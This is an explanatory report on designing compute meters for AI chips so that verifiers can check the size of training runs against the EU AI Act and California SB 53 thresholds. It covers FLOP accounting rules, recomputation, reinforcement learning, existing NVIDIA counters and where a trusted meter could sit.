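# Choosing what AI chips should meter to reveal the size of training runs

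## What a compute meter on an AI chip is for, and how to judge one

A compute meter is a counter on an AI chip that lets someone other than the chip's user work out how much arithmetic the chip has done. AI chips are the processors that data centres use to train and run large AI models. Adding up the readings from every chip used to train a model should give the model's training compute, which is the total number of operations used to produce it. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Speed is measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s.

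Besides arithmetic, chips already measure things such as the cycles in which a unit was busy, bytes moved to and from memory, bytes sent to other chips, and power, mostly for engineers who tune software. All of these go up when a chip trains a model, so a meter might use any of them. The choice depends on who will read the meter and what they need to find out.

### Why developers' own figures may not be enough

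Lawmakers use training compute as a rough proxy for what a model can do because it can be measured. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", and its developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), signed on 29 September 2025, applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. This matters for a meter because the operations that count may be run months apart and on different machines.

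In each case the developer adds up the compute. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compared the EU, the US and the UK and found that all three rely on figures that developers report themselves. None has an independent technical means of checking that a figure is accurate or that a developer has disclosed every run. California's law also relies on documents. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists published governance frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports among developers' duties.

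Outsiders can roughly estimate how much compute a training run used. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a public database of AI models, identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP in a list from mid-2025 and could not rule out another 22. Where a developer had published too little to calculate compute, the institute inferred it from the model's scores on standard tests. When it tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval that ran up to 5. Estimates can differ even when the evidence is better. For Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, the same list has 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, while Epoch AI's table of training clusters has 3.5 × 10^26.

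A regulator can perhaps accept this at home, where a company that lies to its own government risks fines, prosecution and whistleblowers. Rival states can't rely on these deterrents against each other. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) says that major states hesitate to restrict their own AI industries without credible assurance that competitors will do the same. Inspections could supply that assurance, but they would expose technology and national secrets, and a third party that everyone would trust to inspect is very hard to find. A meter might avoid this problem by disclosing one narrow fact. The paper's example is a verifiable statement that a model took less than some number of FLOP to train, with the exact number kept private.

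### The chip and the training run

Most of an AI chip's arithmetic happens in its matrix units, circuits that multiply small grids of numbers and add up the products. NVIDIA, the largest maker of such chips, calls them tensor cores. Slower, more general units beside them handle the other arithmetic, such as rescaling a row of numbers. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), mounted next to the processor, holds the data that the arithmetic needs. Links, together called the interconnect, carry data to other chips in the same server or rack and, more slowly, across the data centre. A power supply feeds all these parts. The chip also has counters spread across it, small registers that tally events such as instructions, clock cycles or bytes.

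A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the chips run a batch of tokens through the model (the forward pass), compare its predictions with the text that came next, and then work backwards to find how each parameter should change (the backward pass). An algorithm called the optimiser applies the changes. This round, called a step, repeats with each new batch. During training, HBM has to hold the weights, the forward pass's intermediate results (activations), and the optimiser's running records. Inference, the use of a finished model, needs only the forward pass.

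The cost of training follows from this fairly directly. Each parameter is the weight of one connection in the network. For every token, the forward pass multiplies a value by that weight and adds the product to a sum, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass costs about twice as much, because it has to work out both how the weights should change and what error to pass back to the layer before. That makes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and hence the usual rule:

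training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database, applies the rule to dense models, which use every parameter to process each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, and only the parameters in those active parts count. The rule gives the number of operations the mathematics requires (model FLOP), which can be less than the number the chips perform (hardware FLOP).

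One can also estimate a training run's compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, their running time, their peak rate and their utilisation, which is the fraction of the peak that they achieve in practice. Epoch AI does this for ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI trained for roughly 2,500 chip-days on NVIDIA's V100. With a peak of 125 × 10^12 FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 0.3, the result is 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Large distributed runs typically reach 30 to 50% utilisation, so even a guess within that range can be wrong by a factor of 1.7, and an outsider often does not know the running time either. A meter would replace these guesses with a measurement.

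### Where the idea comes from

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), whose title refers to a DeepMind language model, proposed the first detailed scheme for making AI chips keep evidence of their own use. A chip's firmware, its built-in low-level software, would interrupt work at random moments and copy the part of the model's weights then in HBM. It would keep a hash of the copy, a short fingerprint that in practice no other data would match. The developer would keep a transcript of each training run, containing the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights. Inspectors would pick chips at random, read the fingerprints, ask for the transcript behind each one, and check that training according to that transcript would have produced those weights. They would work out total compute from the transcript, which would also reveal much else about the run, so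 the chip would not need to count anything.

In this scheme, one incriminating chip is enough to expose a training run, so catching large runs takes few inspections. Shavit calculated that catching runs on the scale of 10^25 FLOP with 90% probability would take 771 chip inspections a year for a developer with 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips. For runs of about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, the number falls to 60. Covering a world stock of ten million faster chips at the 10^25 FLOP scale would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021.

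A counter avoids the hardest parts of Shavit's plan, which are locating the weights in memory and establishing that a transcript is genuine. But a count alone doesn't show what was being trained, or whether anything was being trained at all.

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) call this lighter approach "compute accounting" in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, a report on an August 2024 workshop. The chip would meter clock cycles or some other indicator of activity and sign the reading with a private key that never leaves the chip. Anyone with the matching public key could confirm that the reading came from that chip. The signed reading is of little use if the metric is poorly chosen, and O'Gara and colleagues list which metrics would work best as an open question. Petrie and colleagues go further and propose a second processor, called a guarantee processor,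 between the AI chip and the outside world, inside a tamper-proof enclosure. It would attach a receipt to each intermediate result, giving the number of FLOP used to produce it. Receipts from many chips would add up to a total for the finished model, which could then be reported only as "less than the limit".

Ansari rated twenty hardware mechanisms for governing AI on a four-grade scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". On-chip metering received the third grade, "requires R&D", meaning it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. Ansari considers it among the least mature of the mechanisms that a treaty would most need, although a few ideas, such as training runs that start only after several governments have signed for them, rank lower. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years for development, and that it would take a further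 4 years before enough of the world's chips had the new hardware.

### Three tests

A good meter tracks training compute. Its reading can be converted into a number of operations with a small error that is known beforehand, and the conversion holds for different models and different ways of programming the chip. It is not enough for a counter to rise during training, since nearly anything one could count on the chip does that. It must also be possible to assign the reading to a particular run, because the legal thresholds apply to individual models rather than whole data centers. *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) calculates that capacity per month for the largest site at the end of 2025. Epoch AI puts GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023, at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so twenty such runs come to 4.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The site's total for the month would be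 the same if it had instead trained a single model with about four times the compute of California's threshold.

The meter's reading should also be hard to falsify. An operator who wants a low reading can tamper with the meter, or can rearrange the computation so that a working meter misses part of it. Defences against tampering are much the same whatever the meter counts, but exposure to rearranged work depends on the quantity counted, so it weighs heavily in any comparison of counters. O'Gara and colleagues mention a further evasion, spreading a run over several data centres or cloud companies so that nobody sees the whole. No choice of counter prevents that, or the use of chips without meters. Shavit proposes dealing with unmetered chips by tracking each chip from the factory onwards.

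Finally, the meter should protect the developer's confidential information. Shavit requires that monitoring not carry a high risk of leaking a developer's weights, training data or hyperparameters (the settings of a run, such as the size of its batches). A single total at the end of a run reveals little more than the run's size. A record taken every second could show how long each step lasts and when the run stalled, from which a competitor might infer a good deal about the model. But the detailed record is also harder to fake convincingly, so there is a trade-off between privacy and resistance to cheating.

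Shavit also requires low cost, but this is less useful for choosing between the candidates, because most of them are counters that chips already have in some form.

### Two settings

How demanding these tests are depends on the relationship between the operator, who runs the chips, and the verifier, who reads the meter and may not trust the operator.

The first case is a cloud tenant monitored by its provider. The tenant is the operator, renting chips and sending programs to them. The provider owns the building, installs the firmware and reads the meter. A dishonest tenant can write misleading software but cannot open a chip or replace its firmware. According to Ansari, providers already collect chip-hours, chip types, power draw and network use for billing and similar purposes, so they have much of the data for the hardware estimate, and a meter would mainly add utilisation. Privacy is the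 more sensitive issue, because several large cloud companies also develop models that compete with those of their tenants.

An operator checked by a foreign verifier owns the chips, the building and the power lines, and may have a government's hackers on its side. Shavit calls this a covert adversary, one that will break the rules only if it can still appear compliant. With unlimited physical access, it can probably defeat a chip's built-in protections. But most such attacks damage the chip in ways that are nearly impossible to hide from a later inspection, so Ansari argues that the standard should be evidence of tampering, as in the IAEA's work, rather than chips that can't be tampered with at all. A counter that reports through ordinary system software might be good enough for the cloud provider but worthless to the foreign verifier.

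### A reference run

An invented training run makes it possible to compare counters in numbers. Its chip resembles the H100.

| Quantity | Reference run |
|---|---|
| Model | dense, 400 billion parameters |
| Training data | 16 trillion tokens |
| Training compute | 3.84 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Chips | 16,000 |
| Peak rate per chip | 10^15 FLOP/s |
| HBM per chip | 80 GB, at 3.35 TB/s |
| Power per chip | 700 W |
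| Utilisation | 40% |
| Duration | 6 million seconds (69 days) |
| Steps | one million, of 16 million tokens each |
| Chips per copy of the model | 128 |

The training compute is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.6 × 10^13) FLOP. At 40% of their peak, the 16,000 chips together perform 6.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s, and dividing the training compute by this rate gives the duration. Each step takes six seconds, and each chip performs 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP over the whole run. Stored at two bytes per parameter, the weights alone take up 800 GB, the entire memory of ten chips, and the activations and the optimiser's records also need memory. Each copy of the model is therefore spread over 128 chips. There are 125 copies, which process different parts of the batch and combine their results at every step.

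The run passes the EU's threshold after 18 days and finishes at 38% of California's. A meter that overstated compute by a factor of 2.6 would make the run appear to reach California's threshold, and one that understated it by a factor of 3.8 would make it appear to only just reach the EU's. If an estimate from benchmark scores were off by a factor of five, it could place the run below both thresholds or above both.

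The reference run is close in size to that of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024 and trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,384 H100s, by Epoch AI's figures. Grok 3 was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10^26 FLOP, and the trend at the time implied that about 30 models would pass that mark by the start of 2027. As of September 2026, the largest run known to Epoch AI was for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. It used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or thirteen times the reference run, on 200,000 chips. There are probably larger runs that nobody has disclosed. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year. At that pace, a successor to Grok 4 would have reached 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by July 2026. Runs have also been getting longer. Epoch AI expected them to reach about nine months by around 2027,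 the length beyond which they stop making economic sense, so a meter may have to keep its total for most of a year.

Hardware has grown at a similar pace. The largest data centre in the November figures, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. If all of it trained one model at 40% utilisation, it would complete the reference run in about 18 hours and cross the EU's threshold in less than five. If a verifier read its meters once a week, nine reference runs could be completed between readings.

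## Which operations count as training compute

Suppose a developer declares a training run of 10^25 FLOP, exactly at the EU's threshold, and the meters on its chips add up to 1.5 × 10^25. The developer may still be telling the truth, because the declared figure is probably model FLOP (the operations the mathematics requires), whereas the meters recorded hardware FLOP (the operations the chips performed). "Training compute" in a rule could refer to either, so whoever specifies a meter first has to decide which one it should count.

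### Recomputation

The most common reason for such a gap is a shortage of memory. The backward pass needs the activations that the forward pass produced, and storing them all in HBM takes a lot of space. Training software can instead save only a few, at intervals through the network. When the backward pass needs a missing activation, the chip reruns that part of the forward pass from the nearest saved point. This repeated computation doesn't change the results or improve the model.

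Recomputing every activation adds a second forward pass, which raises compute by a third, from 6 to 8 FLOP per parameter per token. The chips in the reference run would then perform 5.12 × 10^25 FLOP to complete 3.84 × 10^25 FLOP of training. Recomputing only some layers adds less compute. On chips with more memory, the same model and data might need no recomputation, and the meters would record a lower total.

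Recomputation can therefore explain a reading of up to 1.33 × 10^25 FLOP in the example. The other 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP must have another source. Part of it may be attention, the step in which the model compares each token with earlier ones, which the usual rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token omits. Part may be work lost when a machine failed and the run resumed from an older saved copy. But 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP is also enough to train a second model with 70 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens. If the developer recomputed nothing, a verifier who accepted the whole excess as overhead could miss 5 × 10^24 FLOP of undeclared training.

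### The European Commission's rules

The European Commission (2025) covered recomputation, among other topics, in an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission says a developer checking whether a model passes 10^25 FLOP should add up "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". For models without systemic risk, it counts only the compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters.

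The broad total includes the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic data, which is training data produced by a model. If the synthetic data are not public, the developer must count all the forward passes used to generate them, including those for discarded samples. In the annex's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. A developer that merges existing models or starts from existing weights must also include the compute used to produce those weights.

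The Commission lets developers leave out the recomputation of activations, so the developer in the example could properly declare 10^25. Developers can also leave out evaluations and safety testing, the training of reward models (which score another model's answers), and the training of a parent model whose outputs teach a smaller one. The exemptions also cover synthetic data that anyone can download and research that helps only through what the staff learn from it, including failed experiments in generating data. Discarded attempts may therefore count in some cases and not in others. The annex does not mention work lost in a crash.

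These exclusions are large. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, added up the chip time behind Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Development, which includes failed runs and searches for good settings, took 82% of the 8.34 million GPU-hours. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* reports the same pattern at OpenAI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. A meter total for a whole company could therefore be several times the total the Commission wants. The Olmo team also used about 4.9 million GPU-hours to produce synthetic data, on slower AMD chips in a separate supercomputer. Under the Commission's rule, such hours count if the developer keeps the data private but not if it publishes the data, although the chips do the same work in both cases.

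Developers may estimate the total in two ways. The hardware-based approach multiplies the number of chips, time, peak rate and utilisation, as Epoch AI did for ImageGPT. In one of the annex's examples, a language model took 370,000 GPU-hours on H100s. With a peak of 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 50%, this gives 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The architecture-based approach multiplies the number of passes by the operations in each pass, which for large dense language models reduces to the usual rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

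The second formula holds only where attention is a small part of the work. The annex tests for this by comparing the number of parameters with a twelfth of the context length (the number of tokens the model takes in at once), and any modern language model passes. The 2020 scaling-law paper by Kaplan and colleagues, which the annex cites, uses the model's width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token) instead of the number of parameters. By that test, a model with a width of 16,000 would use as much compute on attention as on everything else at a context of about 200,000 tokens.

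The two approaches can also give different results for recomputation. The architecture formula leaves it out automatically. The hardware formula leaves it out only if "utilisation" means useful operations, which the annex does not specify. The permitted error, 30% of the reported estimate, covers some of the difference. A developer who recomputed everything and reported 1.33 × 10^25 FLOP for a run of 10^25 would be within the limit, with an error of 25% of the reported figure, but a report of 1.5 × 10^25 would exceed it, with an error of 33%.

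### Reinforcement learning

Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text, is fairly easy to classify, since nearly all the arithmetic serves to update the weights. Reinforcement learning (RL) mixes weight updates with other work. The model writes many attempts at a problem, called rollouts, and a grader, which may be a simple program or another language model, scores them. A trainer then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely, and the cycle repeats. Writing the rollouts takes only forward passes, one token after another, and puts the same kind of load on a chip as answering a customer's query.

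For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3, Morrison and colleagues found that generating rollouts used 87% of the energy in post-training, the stages after the shared base model. The trainer's chips sat idle about three-quarters of the time, waiting for rollouts. But training on the rollouts probably took more operations than generating them. Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes 6, so if the trainer uses every token once, generation accounts for a quarter of the FLOP.

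Chip time is generally a poor guide to the number of operations in RL. The Olmo trainer processed about 18.7 billion tokens, which took 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP, and generating those tokens once adds 1.2 × 10^21. In the 96,561 GPU-hours of this post-training, H100s at their peak could have performed about 3.5 × 10^23. Even if the model generated several tokens for each one the trainer used, the chips did only a few per cent of the arithmetic they could have done. Epoch AI also assumes lower utilisation for RL than for pre-training, though its range of 5 to 20% is well above this.

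Published figures for RL's share of training vary too widely for a verifier to assume a standard share and correct for it, though they vary partly because they use different units. RL took 17% of all GPU-hours for Olmo 3, including development. For the final 32-billion-parameter reasoning model alone, post-training took about 8%. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) studied how best to divide a fixed compute budget in small models, and found that the best share for RL in a 20-million-parameter model rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. Commercial developers may have used a larger share. According to *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), from Digital Applied's marketing blog, the coding company Cursor disclosed that RL for its Composer 1.5 used more compute than pre-training the base model.

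The Commission's annex does not name RL, but rollouts seem to fall under its rule on synthetic data, so even those the trainer discards would count. It is less clear whether grading them counts, because the Commission exempts the compute for training a reward model but does not mention the compute for running one. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) applied the hardware formula stage by stage to a model that Thomson Reuters built for legal and tax work, and listed the chips that scored RL answers as a separate block. Some of the rewards needed several calls to a language model for every rollout, so whether this block counts could matter for the total.

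A further problem is that whether an operation counts as training compute may depend on what the developer does later. A developer might save its model's answers to customers and later train on the best ones. On a strict reading of the synthetic-data rule, the forward passes that produced those answers would then become training compute, perhaps months after the chips performed them.

One pre-training run can also lead to several models. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. If so, the Commission's rule on existing weights counts the compute from that run toward each model's total. Thomson Reuters started from Qwen3.5-397B, an open model that the Chinese company Alibaba had trained. The Thomson Reuters team never had more than 368 chips, and meters on those chips would have recorded none of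 the pre-training.

### Is FLOP still a useful proxy?

As algorithms improve, developers need fewer operations to reach a given level of capability, so a fixed number of FLOP yields a more capable model each year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists algorithmic progress as a core difficulty of verification. Scher and Thiergart call the size of a pre-training run only "sometimes a proxy for risk" and expect that agreements may later have to cover post-training or inference.

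Thomson is a good example of the problem. The final training run cost less than $450,000 in chip time and raised the base model's average score on the developer's own tests from 73.0 to 78.5. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.5 on the same tests. The tests lean towards legal work, which makes the gain look larger, and the model's coding score fell. Still, a small amount of compute produced a large improvement in the areas the developer cared about.

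It is also doubtful whether operations from different training stages should be added together, because there is no agreed way to convert RL compute into equivalent pre-training compute. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* argues that RL achieves much less per unit of compute than pre-training. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that there is little data on RL scaling, and that RL has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3.

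Those who keep the threshold can concede most of this, because they use it as a first filter. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the Commission chose compute because it combines the number of parameters and the amount of data in one figure that is easy to estimate. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that developers allocate compute in advance and so should know before training ends that they will pass the threshold. Capability tests can't give such early notice. A developer above the threshold can still argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. This defence of the threshold is fair for models trained from scratch, but it is weaker when a developer uses little compute to improve a strong open model, unless the count includes the compute used to train the original weights.

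The threshold may well change. The Commission has a legal duty to update it when necessary. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon pass it, and that the Commission had not committed to an update despite requests from experts and governments. In the United States, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November 2026 to a proposed cutoff of 10^25 FLOP. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* puts leading models at about 10^27, a hundred times higher. Lawmakers could raise a threshold in response to objections like his or lower it to account for algorithmic progress, and a meter that counts operations would work in either case. It would need separate totals for each stage only if lawmakers decided to weight RL differently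 from pre-training.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes proving that a model took fewer than some number of operations to train from showing that this limit reduces the risk. A meter can help only with proving that training stayed under the limit.

### What each definition requires of a meter

An extended version of the reference run shows how much the totals can differ. After pre-training, the model generates 4 trillion tokens in RL and trains on half of them. The chips recompute all activations during training, and failed experiments use another 10^25 FLOP.

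| Work (in 10^24 FLOP) | Weight updates only | Commission's cumulative total | Everything performed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 38.4 | 38.4 | 38.4 |
| RL: updating weights | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| RL: writing rollouts | – | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Recomputed activations | – | – | 14.4 |
| Failed experiments | – | – | 10.0 |
| **Total** | **43.2** | **46.4** | **70.8** |

The total of all operations performed is the easiest to meter, because the counter does not have to distinguish operations by purpose. Here it is 53% above the Commission's figure, but it is a safe upper bound, because if the total is below a limit, so is any part of it. A developer could therefore prove that it stayed below the limit without explaining its workload, provided it did not start from weights trained elsewhere. The drawback is that a developer that recomputes all activations would have to stop at 7.5 × 10^24 model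 FLOP to keep its reading below 10^25.

Converting a counter's reading to model FLOP requires subtracting recomputation. A simple counter cannot distinguish a repeated forward pass from the first one, so the developer would have to declare how much it recomputes. The verifier can at least cap the deduction at a quarter of the reading for training, since full recomputation accounts for 2 of every 8 FLOP. Counting only weight updates also requires separating rollout generation from training, which is manageable if different chips do the two jobs, as with Olmo 3, but harder if the same chips alternate between them.

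The Commission's cumulative total requires the most information. Every reading needs a label that ties it to a model and a stage of training. The developer must keep these records for as long as it builds on the weights, and must obtain compute figures for any weights it took from others. The labels come from the operator, so the verifier needs an independent way to tell training from other work. Mislabelled work could easily use up the entire permitted error of 30%, while a counter that is wrong by a few per cent does little harm.

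The Commission also counts operations equally, whatever their numerical precision. An 8-bit multiplication must add as much to the total as a 16-bit one, although chips usually perform it faster and with less energy. California's threshold includes integer operations, so a meter that counted only floating-point operations would miss part of what that law covers.

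## What current chips count, and where a trusted meter could sit

Even the simplest of these totals, the number of operations a chip has performed, needs a counter that runs continuously for months. Data-centre chips already contain many counters, but engineers built them for tuning software, and most of the figures the chips output are averages over about a second.

### How a hardware counter works

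A hardware counter adds one each time a particular event happens, such as the start of a matrix instruction. A chip has far more kinds of event than registers to count them, so software has to select which events to count. The number in a register is meaningless to a reader who doesn't know which event it was set to count. On an ordinary server, the machine's administrator makes that selection.

An n-bit register returns to zero after 2^n events, so its width limits how long it can count. At 1.7 billion clock cycles per second, a 32-bit cycle counter restarts every 2.5 seconds, while a 64-bit one lasts more than 300 years. Software that reads the 32-bit counter every second can detect each restart and correct for it, but a verifier who reads it once a week cannot tell how many times it restarted.

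A count of operations fills a register much faster than a count of cycles. Each chip in the reference run performs 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so a 64-bit FLOP counter would overflow every 13 hours, or about 130 times during the run. Holding the chip's total of 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP takes 72 bits. The chip could instead count matrix instructions, each of which performs a fixed number of operations. If that number is 4,096, the total is 5.9 × 10^17 instructions, and a 64-bit register would have room for 30 more runs of the same size.

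When software has to count more events than the registers can hold, it counts each one part of the time and scales up the result. NVIDIA's *Profiling*, a page in the documentation for its Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), says that on the T4 chip, DCGM can record the activity of the matrix units and the 32-bit units together, but has to alternate between the matrix units and the separate 16-bit units. This works well for a steady load, but each training step has stretches of multiplication and stretches of communication, and a dishonest operator who knew the counting schedule could exploit the gaps in counting. A meter therefore needs its own register that no other software can reassign.

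### What NVIDIA's chips report

Operators can take readings from NVIDIA's chips through DCGM, which covers whole servers and clusters, or through the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML), a lower-level interface to each chip. Each chip is divided into streaming multiprocessors (SMs), which contain matrix units and general units. Several of the readings are averages over all the SMs on a chip.

| Reading | What it measures | Form |
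|---|---|---|
| GPU utilisation | time in which any program was running on the chip | percentage of the last sample period |
| SM activity | time in which SMs had work assigned, including work that was waiting for data | average |
| Matrix-unit activity | cycles in which the matrix units were active | average |
| Memory activity | cycles in which HBM was sending or receiving data | average |
| NVLink and PCIe traffic | bytes exchanged with other chips and with the rest of the server | average rate |
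| Power | watts | latest value |
| Energy | millijoules since the driver was last loaded | running total |

The best-known of these, GPU utilisation, is the least useful for metering. NVIDIA's *nvmlUtilization_t* defines it as the percentage of a sample period, lasting between a sixth of a second and a second, in which at least one kernel (a program that runs on the GPU) was running. One small kernel on a single SM can therefore produce a reading of 100%. The chips in the reference run would probably also show close to 100%, although they work at 40% of their peak. Using 100% instead of 40% in the hardware formula would give 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, just below California's threshold, rather than 3.84 × 10^25.

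Matrix-unit activity is much closer to what a meter needs to measure. A reading of 20% can mean that a fifth of the SMs worked at full rate the whole time, or that all of them did for a fifth of the time. Both cases involve the same number of matrix instructions, so the difference doesn't affect the total, though it would matter to an engineer looking for a bottleneck.

Converting this reading to operations also requires the clock speed and the numerical precision. In an example in NVIDIA's documentation, a test program keeps the matrix units of an A100, the predecessor of the H100, about 93% active and performs about 253 × 10^12 FLOP/s, which is 81% of the chip's rated peak of 312 × 10^12. A clock running below its rated speed would explain the gap between 93% and 81%, because activity is the share of cycles in which the units are active and doesn't reflect how fast the clock runs.

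Of the readings in the table, only energy is a running total, and it returns to zero whenever the driver reloads. To get a total from the others, a verifier has to multiply each average by the length of its interval and add the results, so any missing interval lowers the total. Intervals can go missing for innocent reasons. DCGM and NVIDIA's developer tools conflict because they use the same counters, and NVIDIA advises administrators to pause DCGM while they use the other tools, which makes DCGM return blanks.

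The chips do seem to keep better records internally. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a part of NVML that calculates averages between any two moments at least 100 milliseconds apart. It uses counters that run continuously, so it misses no bursts of activity. But users cannot retrieve the counters' raw values, which would be more useful for a meter than the averages.

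Even NVIDIA's own documents define the NVLink figure differently. The *Profiling* page describes it as a rate in bytes per second that excludes protocol headers, the addressing information attached to each packet. *Data Collection Rationale* describes the same field as total bytes, including headers. An engineer comparing two jobs can tolerate this inconsistency, but a legal limit needs one definition.

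Neither document lists a count of FLOP. Ansari, citing an analysis by the research organisation RAND, does include FLOP among the things the H100's counters track. The two accounts are compatible because NVIDIA's developer tools can count instructions by type, and a user can calculate FLOP from those counts, while the routine management readings give only activity.

Other makers have their own tools. *DCGM Metrics*, from the documentation for Omnia, a toolkit for running clusters, names ROCm SMI as AMD's counterpart to DCGM. Omnia collects readings from both every ten seconds by default. Google publishes matrix-unit utilisation for its TPU chips, and Amazon's Neuron tools report how busy each core of its Trainium chips is. Percentages from different makers' chips are not directly comparable, so a rule that covers several makers would have to define the event to count, not just name a reading.

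### What it costs to read the counters

DCGM takes one reading per second by default and can take up to ten. NVIDIA describes the overhead as low but gives no figure. The amount of data is small. Taking ten eight-byte readings per second from each of the 16,000 chips in the reference run would produce 1.3 MB per second, or about 8 TB over the whole run. With a running total, the verifier would need only two numbers from each chip, one from the start of the run and one from the end.

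Profiling individual kernels adds much more overhead. A developer tool such as NVIDIA's Nsight Compute can measure many events for one kernel, but it may have to rerun the kernel repeatedly, measuring different events each time. If a full set of measurements took 20 passes, profiling every kernel would stretch the reference run from 69 days to almost four years. The repeated passes would also inflate the operation count that a meter is supposed to record. Developers therefore profile a few representative steps. A verifier could do the same to check a conversion factor, but could not count a whole run this way.

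### Confidential computing and signed readings

Confidential computing lets people run work on someone else's machine without the machine's owner being able to read the data. Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, describes the first NVIDIA GPU to support it. The H100 encrypts whatever enters or leaves it, and in the full confidential mode it also disables its performance counters, because an observer could use them to infer what the tenant is running. The server's management controller, a small separate computer that can normally read temperatures and counters, gets only basic information about the card's health. A development mode keeps the encryption on but leaves the counters readable.

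A tenant who turned on full protection on an H100 in 2023 would also have turned off the most useful readings for a meter. A meter could avoid this conflict by reporting only one total for the whole run, but the chip's maker would have to allow the chip to report that total while protection is on.

The H100 already has the means to sign a counter reading. Each chip has a private key burned into it at the factory. When a verifier sends a random number, the chip returns a report that includes the number and a signature traceable to that key, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. Nertney describes the report as evidence of which chip it is and what firmware and configuration it runs, and does not mention any measure of how much work the chip has done. Adding a counter value to this report looks like the most direct way to get a signed reading. Only NVIDIA could add it, because the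 chip runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The design is also not meant to withstand sophisticated physical attacks, so such a reading would suit the cloud provider better than the foreign verifier.

NVIDIA's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, also separates a chip's identity from its activity. According to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026), the service became generally available in May 2026. An agent, which is a program on the operator's server, sends the DCGM readings to NVIDIA's cloud. In its announcement, NVIDIA describes digital signatures on the evidence that a chip is genuine and correctly configured, but mentions none on the usage readings. If the readings are unsigned, an operator who controls the server could alter them before they leave it. The agent's code is public, so customers can check what it collects, but NVIDIA can't tell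 from this whether a customer is running an unmodified copy.

### Four places for a meter

A trusted meter must produce its reading where the operator cannot interfere. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers the possible locations in more detail than the general proposal for guarantee processors does. A meter farther from the arithmetic is easier to add and audit, but there is less it can measure directly.

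| Place | Measures directly | Verifier must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware on the chip | whatever the existing counters record | the maker's firmware and counter circuits |
| New block on the die | any signal the designers connect to it | the design and manufacture of the block |
| Separate guarantee processor | data passing through it, and the chip's power if it has a sensor | arithmetic inside the chip |
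| Network card | traffic that leaves the server | arithmetic, and traffic that stays within the server or rack |

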